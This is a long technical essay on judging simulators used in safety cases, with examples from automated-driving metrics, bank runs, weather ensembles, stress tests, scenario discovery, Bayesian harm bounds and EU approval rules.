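$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k\leq K}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{k,t}-y_t\rVert$$

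At the fork, a model that predicts both turns now scores well whichever way the driver goes, even if it also predicts 30 crashes into the divider. *MGF* (2024) notes that the calculation ignores every predicted path except the one closest to the real path, and *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) warns that the measure can be a poor guide to the quality of the samples.

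A model can score well on the closest of its predictions by guessing at random. Suppose real drivers turn exactly 20 degrees left or right, and a model draws 32 headings uniformly at random between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The closest of the 32 misses the recorded heading by about 0.9 degrees on average, while a single prediction of straight ahead misses by 20 degrees. The random model looks more than 20 times as accurate, yet a third of its headings are within 10 degrees of straight ahead, so a third of the traffic it simulates still drives roughly at the divider.

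Best-of-several error can show that a model is able to produce the recorded path. A safety case also needs to report how many simulated paths are impossible and how often each kind occurs.

### The Waymo realism metric

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark designed to measure the probability that a simulator assigns to real traffic. Each simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark scores all the simulated paths.

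The evaluation then measures features such as each vehicle's speed, its distance from other objects and whether it collides. For every vehicle and feature, it pools the values from all 32 rollouts into a histogram, then looks up the probability of the value in the recording. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for a scene as

$$R=\sum_d w_d\Big[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\Big]^{1/|V|}$$

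Here *d* is the feature, *a* the road user, *t* the time, *k*\* the histogram bin that holds the recorded value, and *V* the set of road users and times that count toward the score. The brackets contain a geometric mean of the probabilities, and higher scores are better. According to *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025), the 2025 version gives collisions and leaving the road a weight of 25% each, distance to the nearest object and time to collision 10% each, and six other features 5% each.

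Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* page says that the leaderboards remain active. In July, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, compared these scores on the 2025 metric:

| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and heading | 0.3985 |
| CNeVA, the simulator of Lu and colleagues | 0.7145 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
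| SMART-R1, the simulator of Pei and colleagues | 0.7855 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.8330 |

TrajTok and SMART-R1 score 0.0003 apart, and a difference this small can come from how the scores are calculated. TrajTok scores 0.7852 in Pei and colleagues' table but 0.7861 in the table by Ahmadi and colleagues, who give every model full marks for obeying traffic lights because older versions of the metric did not test this. The difference between the two tables is three times the gap between the two simulators.

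The score of 0.8330 comes from submitting 32 copies of what really happened. A perfect simulator of the fork would send half its cars the other way, so it would score lower than the copies, though nobody knows by how much. The gap between 0.7855 and 0.8330 therefore does not show how much room for improvement remains. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the top scores may be close together partly because of the metric's inadequacies.

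A proper score favours the right probabilities over many scenes even if each scene has only one recorded future, just as it does over many days for a weather forecaster who sees one outcome per day. The Waymo metric loses this property when it combines scenes, because it averages logarithms within a scene but converts them back to probabilities before averaging across scenes. In scenes with one scored vehicle, it therefore scores a yes-or-no feature, such as leaving the road, in the same way as the regulator's faulty rule. If the event happens 10% of the time, a simulator that matches this rate averages 0.82 on that feature, while one that never produces the event averages about 0.90. The effect is weaker in scenes with many scored vehicles because the metric averages their logarithms before converting them.

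There is also a 72% chance that all 32 rollouts miss a manoeuvre with a 1% probability. Because the histograms pool all moments, a car that brakes at the start can score the same as one that brakes at the end. Montali and colleagues chose this to allow flexibility in timing, but whether a driver brakes before or after the automated car commits to a turn can determine whether the two cars collide.

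Errors in the recordings also distort the scores. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories from 5,000 scenes and departures from the road in 16.3%, and attributes them mostly to labelling errors. A simulator that copied the recordings exactly except for these events scored only 0.72, so the metric rewards imitating faulty labels. Penalising a simulator for being more careful than people is still right in principle, since a test needs careless drivers too.

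Recordings can also omit the cause of the behavior they show. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that slowed down, probably for an obstruction outside the recording vehicle's view, and left the recording after about four seconds. In one simulator, the car reproduced the slowdown and stopped in the middle of an empty road. In another, it kept driving. The metric gave the first simulation 0.6120 and the second 0.5103.

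The second simulator added a filter against abnormal behaviour to the first. The filter cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, closer to the 5.2% in the recordings, but the realism score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189. Similarly, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a higher collision rate than models trained mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

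In a safety case, a high score is reasonable evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic, but weak evidence about rare behaviour. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has few examples of rare driving behaviour, and that entrants who removed collisions from their simulations could be removing some of this behaviour, because real drivers are sometimes distracted.

### Checking calibration

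A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast with probability *p* happen in about a fraction *p* of cases. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, apply this to a system that uses a learned simulator to predict the probability that a small racing car steered by camera will stay on the track. If the system is calibrated and predicts 90% on 1,000 occasions, the car should stay on the track on about 900 of them. They found that, over long periods, calibrated probabilities were easier to predict than definite safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

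For a quantity such as a bank's loss, a developer can find the percentile of each forecast at which the actual outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The pattern of any departure helps to identify the fault:

- With variance collapse, too many outcomes fall near 0 and 100.
- With the calm-only deposit forecast, one outcome in ten falls at almost exactly 100.
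- With the normal curve that has the right mean and variance, nine outcomes in ten fall between about the 33rd and 42nd percentiles.

The last two patterns would be hard to miss in 100 bank-years of data, even though the calm-only forecast has a CRPS close to the ideal.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A bank that always reports a 10% chance of a run is calibrated if runs occur in 10% of years, even if a better-informed forecaster could say 1% in most years and 91% in the others. A forecast can also be calibrated overall but not within groups that the forecaster cannot see. The 10% forecast is far too low in years with a rumour and too high in other years.

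### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into a region that contains the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It requires a set of *n* real cases that the developer did not use for training. The developer first chooses a measure of how badly an outcome fits the forecast, such as its distance from the predicted value, and calculates this misfit for each case. The threshold *q* is the misfit ranked

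$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

from the smallest, where α is the allowed error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 5%, it is the 95th smallest. The region for a new case contains every outcome whose misfit is at most *q*.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same process as the others, its misfit is equally likely to take any rank among all *n* + 1. With 99 other cases, the chance that its misfit is among the 95 smallest is 95%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the simulator, although a bad simulator produces larger regions.

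The choice of misfit determines whether the region can have a gap. Distance from the mean always gives a single interval. If the misfit is instead low where the forecast density is high, the region consists of every outcome above some density, and it can split into several pieces. A third option is to sort the past cases into calm years and runs after the event, set a separate threshold for each group and combine the two regions. With plenty of data, the bank's 95% regions would be:

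| Misfit | Region for the loss, % of deposits | Calm years covered | Runs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | −40.8 to 60 | 100% | 50% |
| Low density under the true distribution | 1.1 to 6.9 and 56.3 to 63.7 | 99.6% | 54% |
| Separate thresholds for each group | 2.0 to 6.0 and 50.2 to 69.8 | 95% | 95% |

All three regions meet the 95% guarantee on average. The first is nearly eight times as wide as the second and mostly empty, yet it still misses the worse half of all runs. The second correctly shows two separate outcomes but covers barely half of the runs. At a target of 89%, it would leave out runs entirely and still meet the guarantee.

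The 95% coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, including all values of the hidden causes. Coverage can be lower when there is a rumour, or for drivers who intend to turn left. A safety case could therefore report 95% coverage for a method whose prediction region contains the outcome in every harmless case but only half of the dangerous ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each group extends the guarantee to every group, but only if someone can identify the groups afterwards and has enough examples of each. A 95% threshold for bank runs requires at least 19 past runs, or about 190 bank-years of data. If one rumour caused all 19 runs, the counting argument fails because those runs are not independent evidence about the next rumour.

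Conformal prediction also cannot restore an outcome that the simulator lacks. If the simulator produces only calm years but the real data include runs, the density-based 95% region would stretch from −52 to 60. It would cover half the runs but would not show that the middle is empty. If the data contain no runs, the region would cover only calm years.

The guarantee no longer holds when the process changes. Data from one planner do not calibrate forecasts for another if other drivers react to it differently. Mao and colleagues found that, even with the same controller, images predicted far ahead drift away from those used to train their safety evaluator. They adapt the evaluator to the drift as it happens.

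### When no run has failed

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent simulations and none fails. If the failure rate is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

The log contains 10,000 simulated approaches to the fork and no collisions, so it supports a claim of at most 3 collisions in 10,000 approaches. One collision would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

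Only independent runs count as separate trials. If a simulator of 1,000 banks draws one rumour a year and applies it to all of them, five simulated years without a failure are five trials, not 5,000, so the upper bound on the chance of a bad year is 45%.

The bound also concerns the simulator's failure rate. If every simulated driver heads for the divider, 10,000 clean approaches show that the automated car copes with a kind of driver who does not exist. Let *m* be the share of real approaches that belong to kinds the simulator never produces. If the simulator is accurate about all other kinds, the most that the developer can claim is

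$$p_{\text{real}}\leq(1-m)\,\frac3n+m$$

because the car might fail in every missing case. With *m* at 10%, the bound is 10.03% after 10,000 runs and never falls below 10%, however many more the developer adds.

### Searching for rare failures

Running more simulations is an inefficient way to find rare failures, even when the simulator can produce them. Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 is distracted, and the planner crashes in 20% of encounters with such drivers. The crash rate is then 2 in 100,000, and 10,000 ordinary runs have an 82% chance of producing no crashes.

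Importance sampling makes the rare cause common and then corrects for it. If *p*(*x*) is the natural probability of a situation and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The developer could make half of the simulated drivers distracted and weight each crash by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Ten thousand runs would then produce about 1,000 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 50 million runs for the same precision.

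A precise estimate of the crash rate is misleading if it uses the wrong natural probability of driver distraction. If one real driver in 1,000 is distracted, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The probability of distraction has to come from real traffic.

A steerable simulator can supply the unusual drivers, but steering can also produce unrealistic ones. Lu and colleagues built a simulator that can adjust drivers' speed, acceleration, caution and how well they stay within the road's edges. When asked for slower driving, an early version stopped 76% of the vehicles. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Lu and colleagues recommend checking for such faults whenever control is measured.

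Another method, splitting, works towards a failure in stages. The developer keeps the rollouts that come closest to a crash, starts several new ones from each, and repeats. If a crash is five stages away and 10% of rollouts get through each stage, the estimated crash rate is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. But new rollouts start only from near misses already found, so if the early ones all involve drivers who turn left, splitting may never reach a worse crash with drivers who turn right.

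Both methods change only how often the simulator shows what it can already produce.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of an entirely new type. If *N*₁ types have appeared exactly once in *n* observations, the estimate is

$$P(\text{new type})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

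The reasoning is to remove each observation in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. A type that appeared only once will not, so *N*₁/*n* is the share of observations whose type is missing from the rest of the sample.

Suppose a developer sorts 2,000 recorded approaches to the fork into kinds of manoeuvre, and 12 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next approach will be a new kind is about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%. This estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones are.

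The same formula can be falsely reassuring when applied to rollouts. A simulator that can produce only two manoeuvres will produce each of them thousands of times in 10,000 runs. No type appears just once, so the estimated chance of something new is zero. That estimate is correct for the simulator but doesn't measure the chance of a new manoeuvre on the road.

The developer can test the simulator directly by taking recordings of real approaches that were not used in training and checking whether the simulator ever produces something similar to each one. If all of 2,000 independent recordings have a match, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of real approaches are of a kind the simulator lacks. Adding the 0.03% from the 10,000 clean simulations gives a bound of 0.18% on the real collision rate, with at least 90% confidence because either bound might fail. This still assumes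 that the simulator is accurate about the kinds of approach it does produce, including how common they are. Another million clean simulations would lower the bound only to 0.15%, while another 2,000 matched recordings would lower it to about 0.1%.

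## Scenario methods

The bounds on the collision rate at the fork depend on how often each kind of approach happens on real roads. For some hidden causes, nobody has an estimate of the frequency. A bank that has never had a run cannot tell from its own records whether the chance of one is 1% a year or 20%. A scenario is a described course of events, with or without a probability attached. The bank can use one to work out what a run would do, and prepare for it, before anyone knows how likely a run is.

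### Scenarios drawn from forecasts

Weather centres make scenarios from their ensembles. A forecaster has little time to study 51 maps of Europe, and the average of the 51 may show weather that appears in none of them. ECMWF training slides (2019) describe sorting the 51 forecasts into at most six groups by similarity. *New clustering products*, by Ferranti and Corti, shows three groups for a forecast of 2 February 2011, looking five to seven days ahead.

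ECMWF's user guide *Clustering* gives two ways to summarise a group, using either the average of its members or the single member closest to the centre. The single member is the better choice for a safety case because the model produced that course of events. A group average can still fall between two outcomes that the grouping failed to separate, such as two possible landfalls of the same storm.

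The share of forecasts in each group can serve as a rough probability. Specq (2022) split a Météo-France ensemble forecast of temperatures for April to June 2022 into groups of 36 and 15 forecasts, or 71% and 29%. These shares are only as reliable as the ensemble. While every forecast still showed Typhoon Khanun heading for China, no method of grouping them could have predicted its turn towards Japan.

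*Operational and prototype ensemble clustering post-processing approaches at the Met Office* (Neal, Titley and colleagues, 2024) describes an operational system that assigns each forecast to one of 30 weather patterns defined in advance. If no forecast predicts a pattern, its category is empty, and a forecaster can ask why. Britain's Met Office is also testing groups based on where heavy rain or damaging wind would occur, which may suit users better than groups based on general airflow.

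Grouping outcomes does not prove that they have separate modes. A program set to find two groups in a single bell curve will split it at the mean and produce two "scenarios", each centred 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. A developer who groups traffic rollouts this way should check for a real gap between the groups.

### Scenarios written by planners

Planners wrote scenarios by hand long before weather centres computed them. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began to set out step by step how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. There were no records of past nuclear wars from which to estimate their frequency, and Kahn wanted officials to think through events they preferred to ignore.

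Pierre Wack took up the method at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his team described a future in which the exporting countries restricted production and the price jumped, although most of the industry expected supply to keep growing. When Arab producers cut their output in October 1973, Shell's managers had already considered how they would respond. Wack based his reasoning on what the exporters stood to gain rather than on a probability. He saw that some of them had little reason to pump more oil if they could not use the extra money.

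Shell is one famous success, and companies that gained nothing from scenarios rarely become case studies. There is little rigorous research on whether scenario planning improves decisions, and the word "scenario" covers many different practices. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) had to begin their review of the techniques, *The current state of scenario development*, by sorting out definitions of the term.

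Written scenarios can also reintroduce the average. Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, warned against sets of three because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. For the bank, a planner might describe a calm year with a 4% loss of deposits, a run with a 60% loss, and a "moderate" case with a 32% loss. The moderate case almost never happens, but it looks like the sensible one to plan for.

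### Bank stress tests

After the 2008 financial crisis, American supervisors made scenario tests compulsory for large banks. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession and calculates its effect on the banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In the 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10%, share prices fall by 58%, and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 32 banks lose nearly $708 billion in total. Their combined capital falls from 12.8% of risk-weighted assets to 11.2%, far above the required minimum of 4.5%.

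Everything goes wrong at the same time in this recession, as it would if all the banks shared one hidden cause, and nobody has to estimate how likely that is. But the test covers only one recession, in which interest rates fall, the ten-year rate by 1.8 percentage points. Falling rates raise the value of the bonds that banks hold, so a bank whose main danger is a rise in rates can pass. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The test also measures capital, not cash, so a bank could do well in it and still be unable to pay everybody who wants to withdraw.

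Critics object that the choice of scenario is arbitrary. GARP (2026) reports that bank trade groups praised the Federal Reserve for publishing its 2026 scenarios for comment but warned that it still had too much discretion. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to invite comments on the scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, had already argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate.

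A bank can fairly complain if its capital requirement depends on a hypothetical recession chosen without explanation. But a bank that knows the scenario well in advance can prepare for that recession alone. Testing several scenarios would ease both problems because each one would matter less.

The Federal Reserve's new stress test rules combine results in two ways. 鲍 explains in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the vote, that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and only the one with the larger loss will count. From 2028, however, the capital requirement will use the mean of the last two annual results, a change meant to help make requirements steadier.

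Suppose a bank's capital ratio would fall by 2 points in one year's recession scenario and by 6 in the next year's. A buffer based on the mean, 4 points, would be larger than the first scenario requires but too small for the second. As with two simulators' forecasts, averaging is reasonable if the results differ only because of noise. If the second scenario exposed a weakness that the first did not, the buffer needs to cover the 6-point fall.

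Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official whom 鲍 quotes, would stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. This is closer to what Wack did at Shell.

### Scenario-based vehicle testing

Developers of automated cars use scenarios because ordinary driving contains so few dangerous moments. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe four levels of detail, which the earlier left-turn example can illustrate:

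- A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language: the automated car waits to turn left while another car approaches.
- An abstract scenario expresses the same situation in a form that a computer can read.
- A logical scenario gives ranges, such as an approaching car 30 to 70 metres away that brakes by 0 to 3 metres per second every second.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 40 metres away and braking by 2.

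Each logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so engineers have to choose which ones to run and when to stop. They commonly divide each range into steps and test every combination. Zhao and colleagues object that the step size is arbitrary, and the careful planner shows that it can determine whether the tests find a crash. The planner turns if the other car has slowed by half a metre per second after one second, and clears the crossing after six. At the speed and distance in the earlier example, it crashes when the other car brakes at between 0.5 and 1.1 metres per second squared. An engineer who tests braking rates of 0, 1, 2 and 3 will find the crash, but one who tests 0, 1.5 and 3 will miss it and can still report that the tests covered every step.

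Full coverage also leaves the remaining risk unknown, because it does not show how often each scenario happens on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing one failure in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing 100 of these prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single five-year bug. Searching for extreme scenarios may find many bugs that rarely cause failures, while ordinary driving tends to reveal those that cause them more often.

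They propose weighting the failure rate in each scenario by how common that scenario is, wherever developers have those frequencies. They conclude that neither scenario testing nor accumulated mileage is always better. That seems right, but their method doesn't address cases in which nobody knows the weights.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, is a method for those cases. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies it to plans for reducing stress in Copenhagen and classes it as a method for deep uncertainty. The analyst starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast, runs it under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and looks for the combinations in which it does worse than the alternatives. This last step is called scenario discovery, and Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set it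 out in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010).

Suppose the developers of the careful planner no longer trust the assumption that drivers either keep going or brake by 2 metres per second every second. They simulate 10,000 approaches at 10 metres per second, with distances spread evenly between 30 and 70 metres and braking spread evenly between 0 and 3. If *b* is the braking and *d* the distance, the planner turns and crashes when

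$$b \geq 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad d < 60 - 18b$$

About 1,020 runs end in a crash. The developers chose the even spread to explore the possibilities, not to describe real drivers, so this does not mean the planner would crash in 10% of real encounters.

The developers would see only a list of runs and crashes, without the formula. A search program then looks for a simple description of the crashes, made up of a range for each of a few variables. One widely used program starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of crashes among the remaining runs. Bryant and Lempert judge the result by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the ranges, and its density, the share of runs inside the ranges that fail. They also want few enough conditions for a person to understand.

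| Braking (metres per second, every second) | Distance (metres) | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.1 | 30 to 45 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 30 to 48 | 93% | 70% |
| 0.5 to 1.67 | 30 to 51 | 100% | 50% |

The first row describes a scenario in which a driver less than 45 metres away slows gently and then carries on. This half-yielding driver was earlier an artefact of averaging, but some real drivers may lift their foot from the accelerator at a junction without meaning to stop, and the developers can search their recordings for them.

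The developers then change the plan and run everything again. If the planner turns only when the other car has slowed by at least 1.7 metres per second, it crashes in none of the runs. But it turns in only 43% of them, while the original planner turned safely in 73%. The developers can see this trade-off without knowing how common gentle braking is.

In a well-known application, Groves, Fischbach and colleagues at RAND simulated the Colorado River's reservoirs under thousands of futures (*Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, 2013). The upstream states, which must let a certain amount of water pass downstream, were at risk of falling short when both the long-term average flow dropped below 13.8 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres) and the flow over some eight-year drought averaged less than 11.2 million. The downstream states were at risk when the long-term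 average fell below 15 million, roughly the historical level, and the flow over an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Managers who disagreed about climate change could still agree to watch for these conditions. Uncertain Futures' overview *Scenario discovery* lists many other uses in water management and climate policy.

Scenario discovery makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, but somebody still has to pick the variables and their ranges. If the developers leave out cyclists, no search will find a crash with one. Still, a critic can dispute a published range more easily than the judgement behind a single invented recession.

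### Deciding without a probability

Without a probability for a scenario, analysts cannot tell whether protecting against it is worth the money. They usually respond by calculating how likely the scenario would have to be to change the decision.

Take the bank with $100 million of deposits, which earns 2 cents a year on each dollar it lends. Raising its cash buffer from 20% to 70% of deposits means holding another $50 million in cash, at a cost of $1 million a year. In a run, the larger buffer prevents nearly all of an average shortfall of $40 million. If each dollar of shortfall does a dollar of harm, the larger buffer pays for itself when the chance of a run is above

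$$\frac{1}{40}=2.5\%$$

An optimist who puts the chance of a run at 5% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% should both choose the larger buffer. Only someone who thinks runs happen less than once in 40 years has reason to disagree. But if estimates ranged from 1% to 20%, the bank would still need a better estimate, or a reason to care more about survival than about average profit.

### A guarantee from sampled scenarios

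Engineers use the word "scenario" for something narrower in a method called the scenario approach, where each scenario is one random draw of the uncertain quantities. The designer collects *N* of them and chooses the cheapest decision that works in all of them. In 2008 Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved how well that decision can be expected to work in a new scenario. If *V* is the probability that it fails, ε the highest acceptable value of *V*, and *d* the number of decision variables, then

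$$P(V>\varepsilon)\leq\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

The bank's buffer is a single decision variable, so only the first term of the sum remains, (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose the bank draws 688 yearly losses and sets its buffer equal to the largest. It wants the buffer to fail in at most 1% of years. Call the loss that only 1% of years exceed the danger line. The buffer is too small only if all 688 draws fell below that line, which has a probability of

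$$0.99^{688}\approx 0.00099$$

With 99.9% confidence, the buffer fails in at most 1% of years. With 687 draws, the confidence would be just under 99.9%. A second decision variable raises the required number of draws to 920, because a more flexible decision can fit the particular draws more closely.

*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) explains that there are two sources of chance. The 1% concerns the loss in a future year, and the 99.9% concerns the 688 random draws on which the bank based its decision.

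The designer does not need to know the distribution of the losses, so the theorem can still apply when outcomes fall into two separate groups. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) sets out the theorem's other conditions. The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. For any set of draws, some decision must satisfy all of them, and the best such decision must be unique. The problem must also be convex, which means that if two decisions work in a scenario, every decision between them works too.

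Buffers meet the last condition, since any buffer between two adequate ones is also adequate. The original theorem does not cover decisions that fail it, such as steering round an obstacle, where averaging two good options can produce a bad one. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020) describes an extension to decisions in general, in which the designer calculates the risk after seeing the solution instead of setting it in advance.

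The formula assumes independent draws from the right distribution, which are hard to get. Records of 688 real years do not exist, and losses at banks affected by the same rumour are not independent. If a learned simulator supplies the losses instead, the guarantee covers only outcomes the simulator can produce, as does the bound from failure-free runs.

The guarantee can also hold while the bank remains exposed to a run. If runs came once in 1,000 years, about half of all sets of 688 draws would contain no run. From such a set, the method would recommend a buffer of about 7% of deposits, which would fail in every run. The guarantee would still be true, because runs would occur in far less than 1% of years. A bank that wants protection against runs has to add a run to the scenarios by hand, as a supervisor does in a stress test.

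### The worst plausible theory

A developer may also be unsure which of several models of the world is right. Suppose there are two theories about why approaching cars slow down at a certain junction. In the first, drivers are giving way, and only one slowing car in 1,000 carries on through the crossing. In the second, drivers are slowing for a bump in the road, and 40% carry on. The developer initially considers the theories equally likely, but after watching some traffic gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. These updated probabilities are the posterior weights.

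If the planner turns in front of a slowing car, the average probability of a crash is

$$0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.4\approx0.021$$

Neither theory gives this figure, but it is a sensible estimate for a single turn if the weights are right. However, the reason drivers slow down is the same for every turn at the junction, so over 1,000 turns the planner will cause either about one crash or about 400, not the 21 that the average implies.

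Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the highest risk estimate among plausible theories instead. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that person. If the committee acts only when its most worried plausible member accepts the risk, the true risk cannot be higher than that member's estimate.

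"Plausible" has an exact meaning here. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If δ is the allowed chance of error and *P*(true) is the weight that the true theory had before any evidence, α has to satisfy

$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\text{true})$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the theories kept is at least as high as the true harm probability, however long the system runs.

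The proof depends on a limit to how far evidence can lower the true theory's weight. At the junction, that weight starts at 0.5, so 1 divided by the weight starts at 2. Bengio and colleagues show that this quantity does not rise on average as observations come in, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. It reaches 20 when the weight falls to 0.05, so the probability that the weight always stays above 0.05 is at least 0.9.

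With an error allowance of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.5, α must be below 0.05. The combined weight of both theories is 1, so the second theory, with a weight of 0.05, stays in. The bound on the probability of a crash is therefore 0.4, the larger of 0.001 and 0.4, and it holds with probability at least 0.9. A planner that accepts a risk of at most 1% would have to wait.

Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, which is the largest product of a theory's harm and its weight, divided by δ*P*(true). At the junction this is 0.02 / 0.05, again 0.4. If the bump theory had a weight of 0.5, the bound would be 4, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

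The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. If drivers slow down because of a speed camera and nobody has thought of that, 0.001 and 0.4 may both be far from the truth. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory but makes the method more cautious. With 1,000 theories that start out equally likely, and the same allowance for error, α must be below 0.0001, so even very improbable theories can block an action.

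Bengio and colleagues observed this caution in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an explosion ended the episode whenever a reward exceeded a limit. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, taking the maximum worked about as well as taking the plain average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, though the average has no comparable guarantee about the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list controlling overcaution among their open problems, along with calculating the weights for realistic theories.

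Caution has a smaller downside when the developer can gather evidence without taking the risk. At the junction, the automated car can wait and watch other cars. A slowing car stops with probability 0.999 under the first theory and 0.6 under the bump theory. If five slowing cars in a row stop, the weight of the bump theory falls from 0.05 to 0.004. The developer could then tighten the error allowance from 0.1 to 0.01, set α at 0.0049 and still drop the bump theory, which would lower the bound from 0.4 to 0.001.

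## Standards of evidence for simulator-based safety cases

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a credibility assessment from any manufacturer that uses simulation to get a fully automated vehicle approved. This assessment is a documented check that the simulator is good enough for the way its results are used.

### What the EU rule requires

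Manufacturers may support an application with simulations, track tests and road tests, but not with simulations alone. The approval authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, including tests with a pedestrian crossing the lane and with another car cutting in.

The manufacturer must compare the simulator's output with real measurements, such as speeds, positions and times to collision. It decides how close the match must be and has to justify that choice. It then estimates the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, works out how this affects the results, and adds safety margins where necessary. The outcome defines the conditions in which the simulator may support the approval.

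Manufacturers must also ensure that simulators with a random element are "characterised in terms of their variance" and can repeat a run exactly. Exact repetition is valuable when the outcome depends on a hidden cause, such as a driver's intention, because engineers can test two planners against the same simulated driver with the same intention.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rule in March 2026 but did not change its credibility requirements. It mainly added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, to prepare for sales beyond the previous limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

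### Why variance cannot reveal two modes

In the left-turn example, half of the oncoming drivers keep going and half brake by 2 metres per second every second, so the mean and variance of the braking are both 1. A simulator could match both figures by drawing each driver's braking from a bell curve centred on 1, which would make half-yielding the most common behaviour.

| Braking of oncoming drivers | Mean | Variance | Crashes, hasty planner | Crashes, careful planner |
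|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 2 (real drivers) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Bell curve centred on 1 | 1 | 1 | 42% | 24% |
| Everyone at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The manufacturer can detect the problem with the simulator in the last row by comparing its variance with that of real braking. Variance cannot distinguish the first two rows, although they lead to different conclusions about whether the careful planner is safe. Here the normal curve indicates a danger that does not exist, whereas in the bank example a normal curve with the correct variance hid a real danger.

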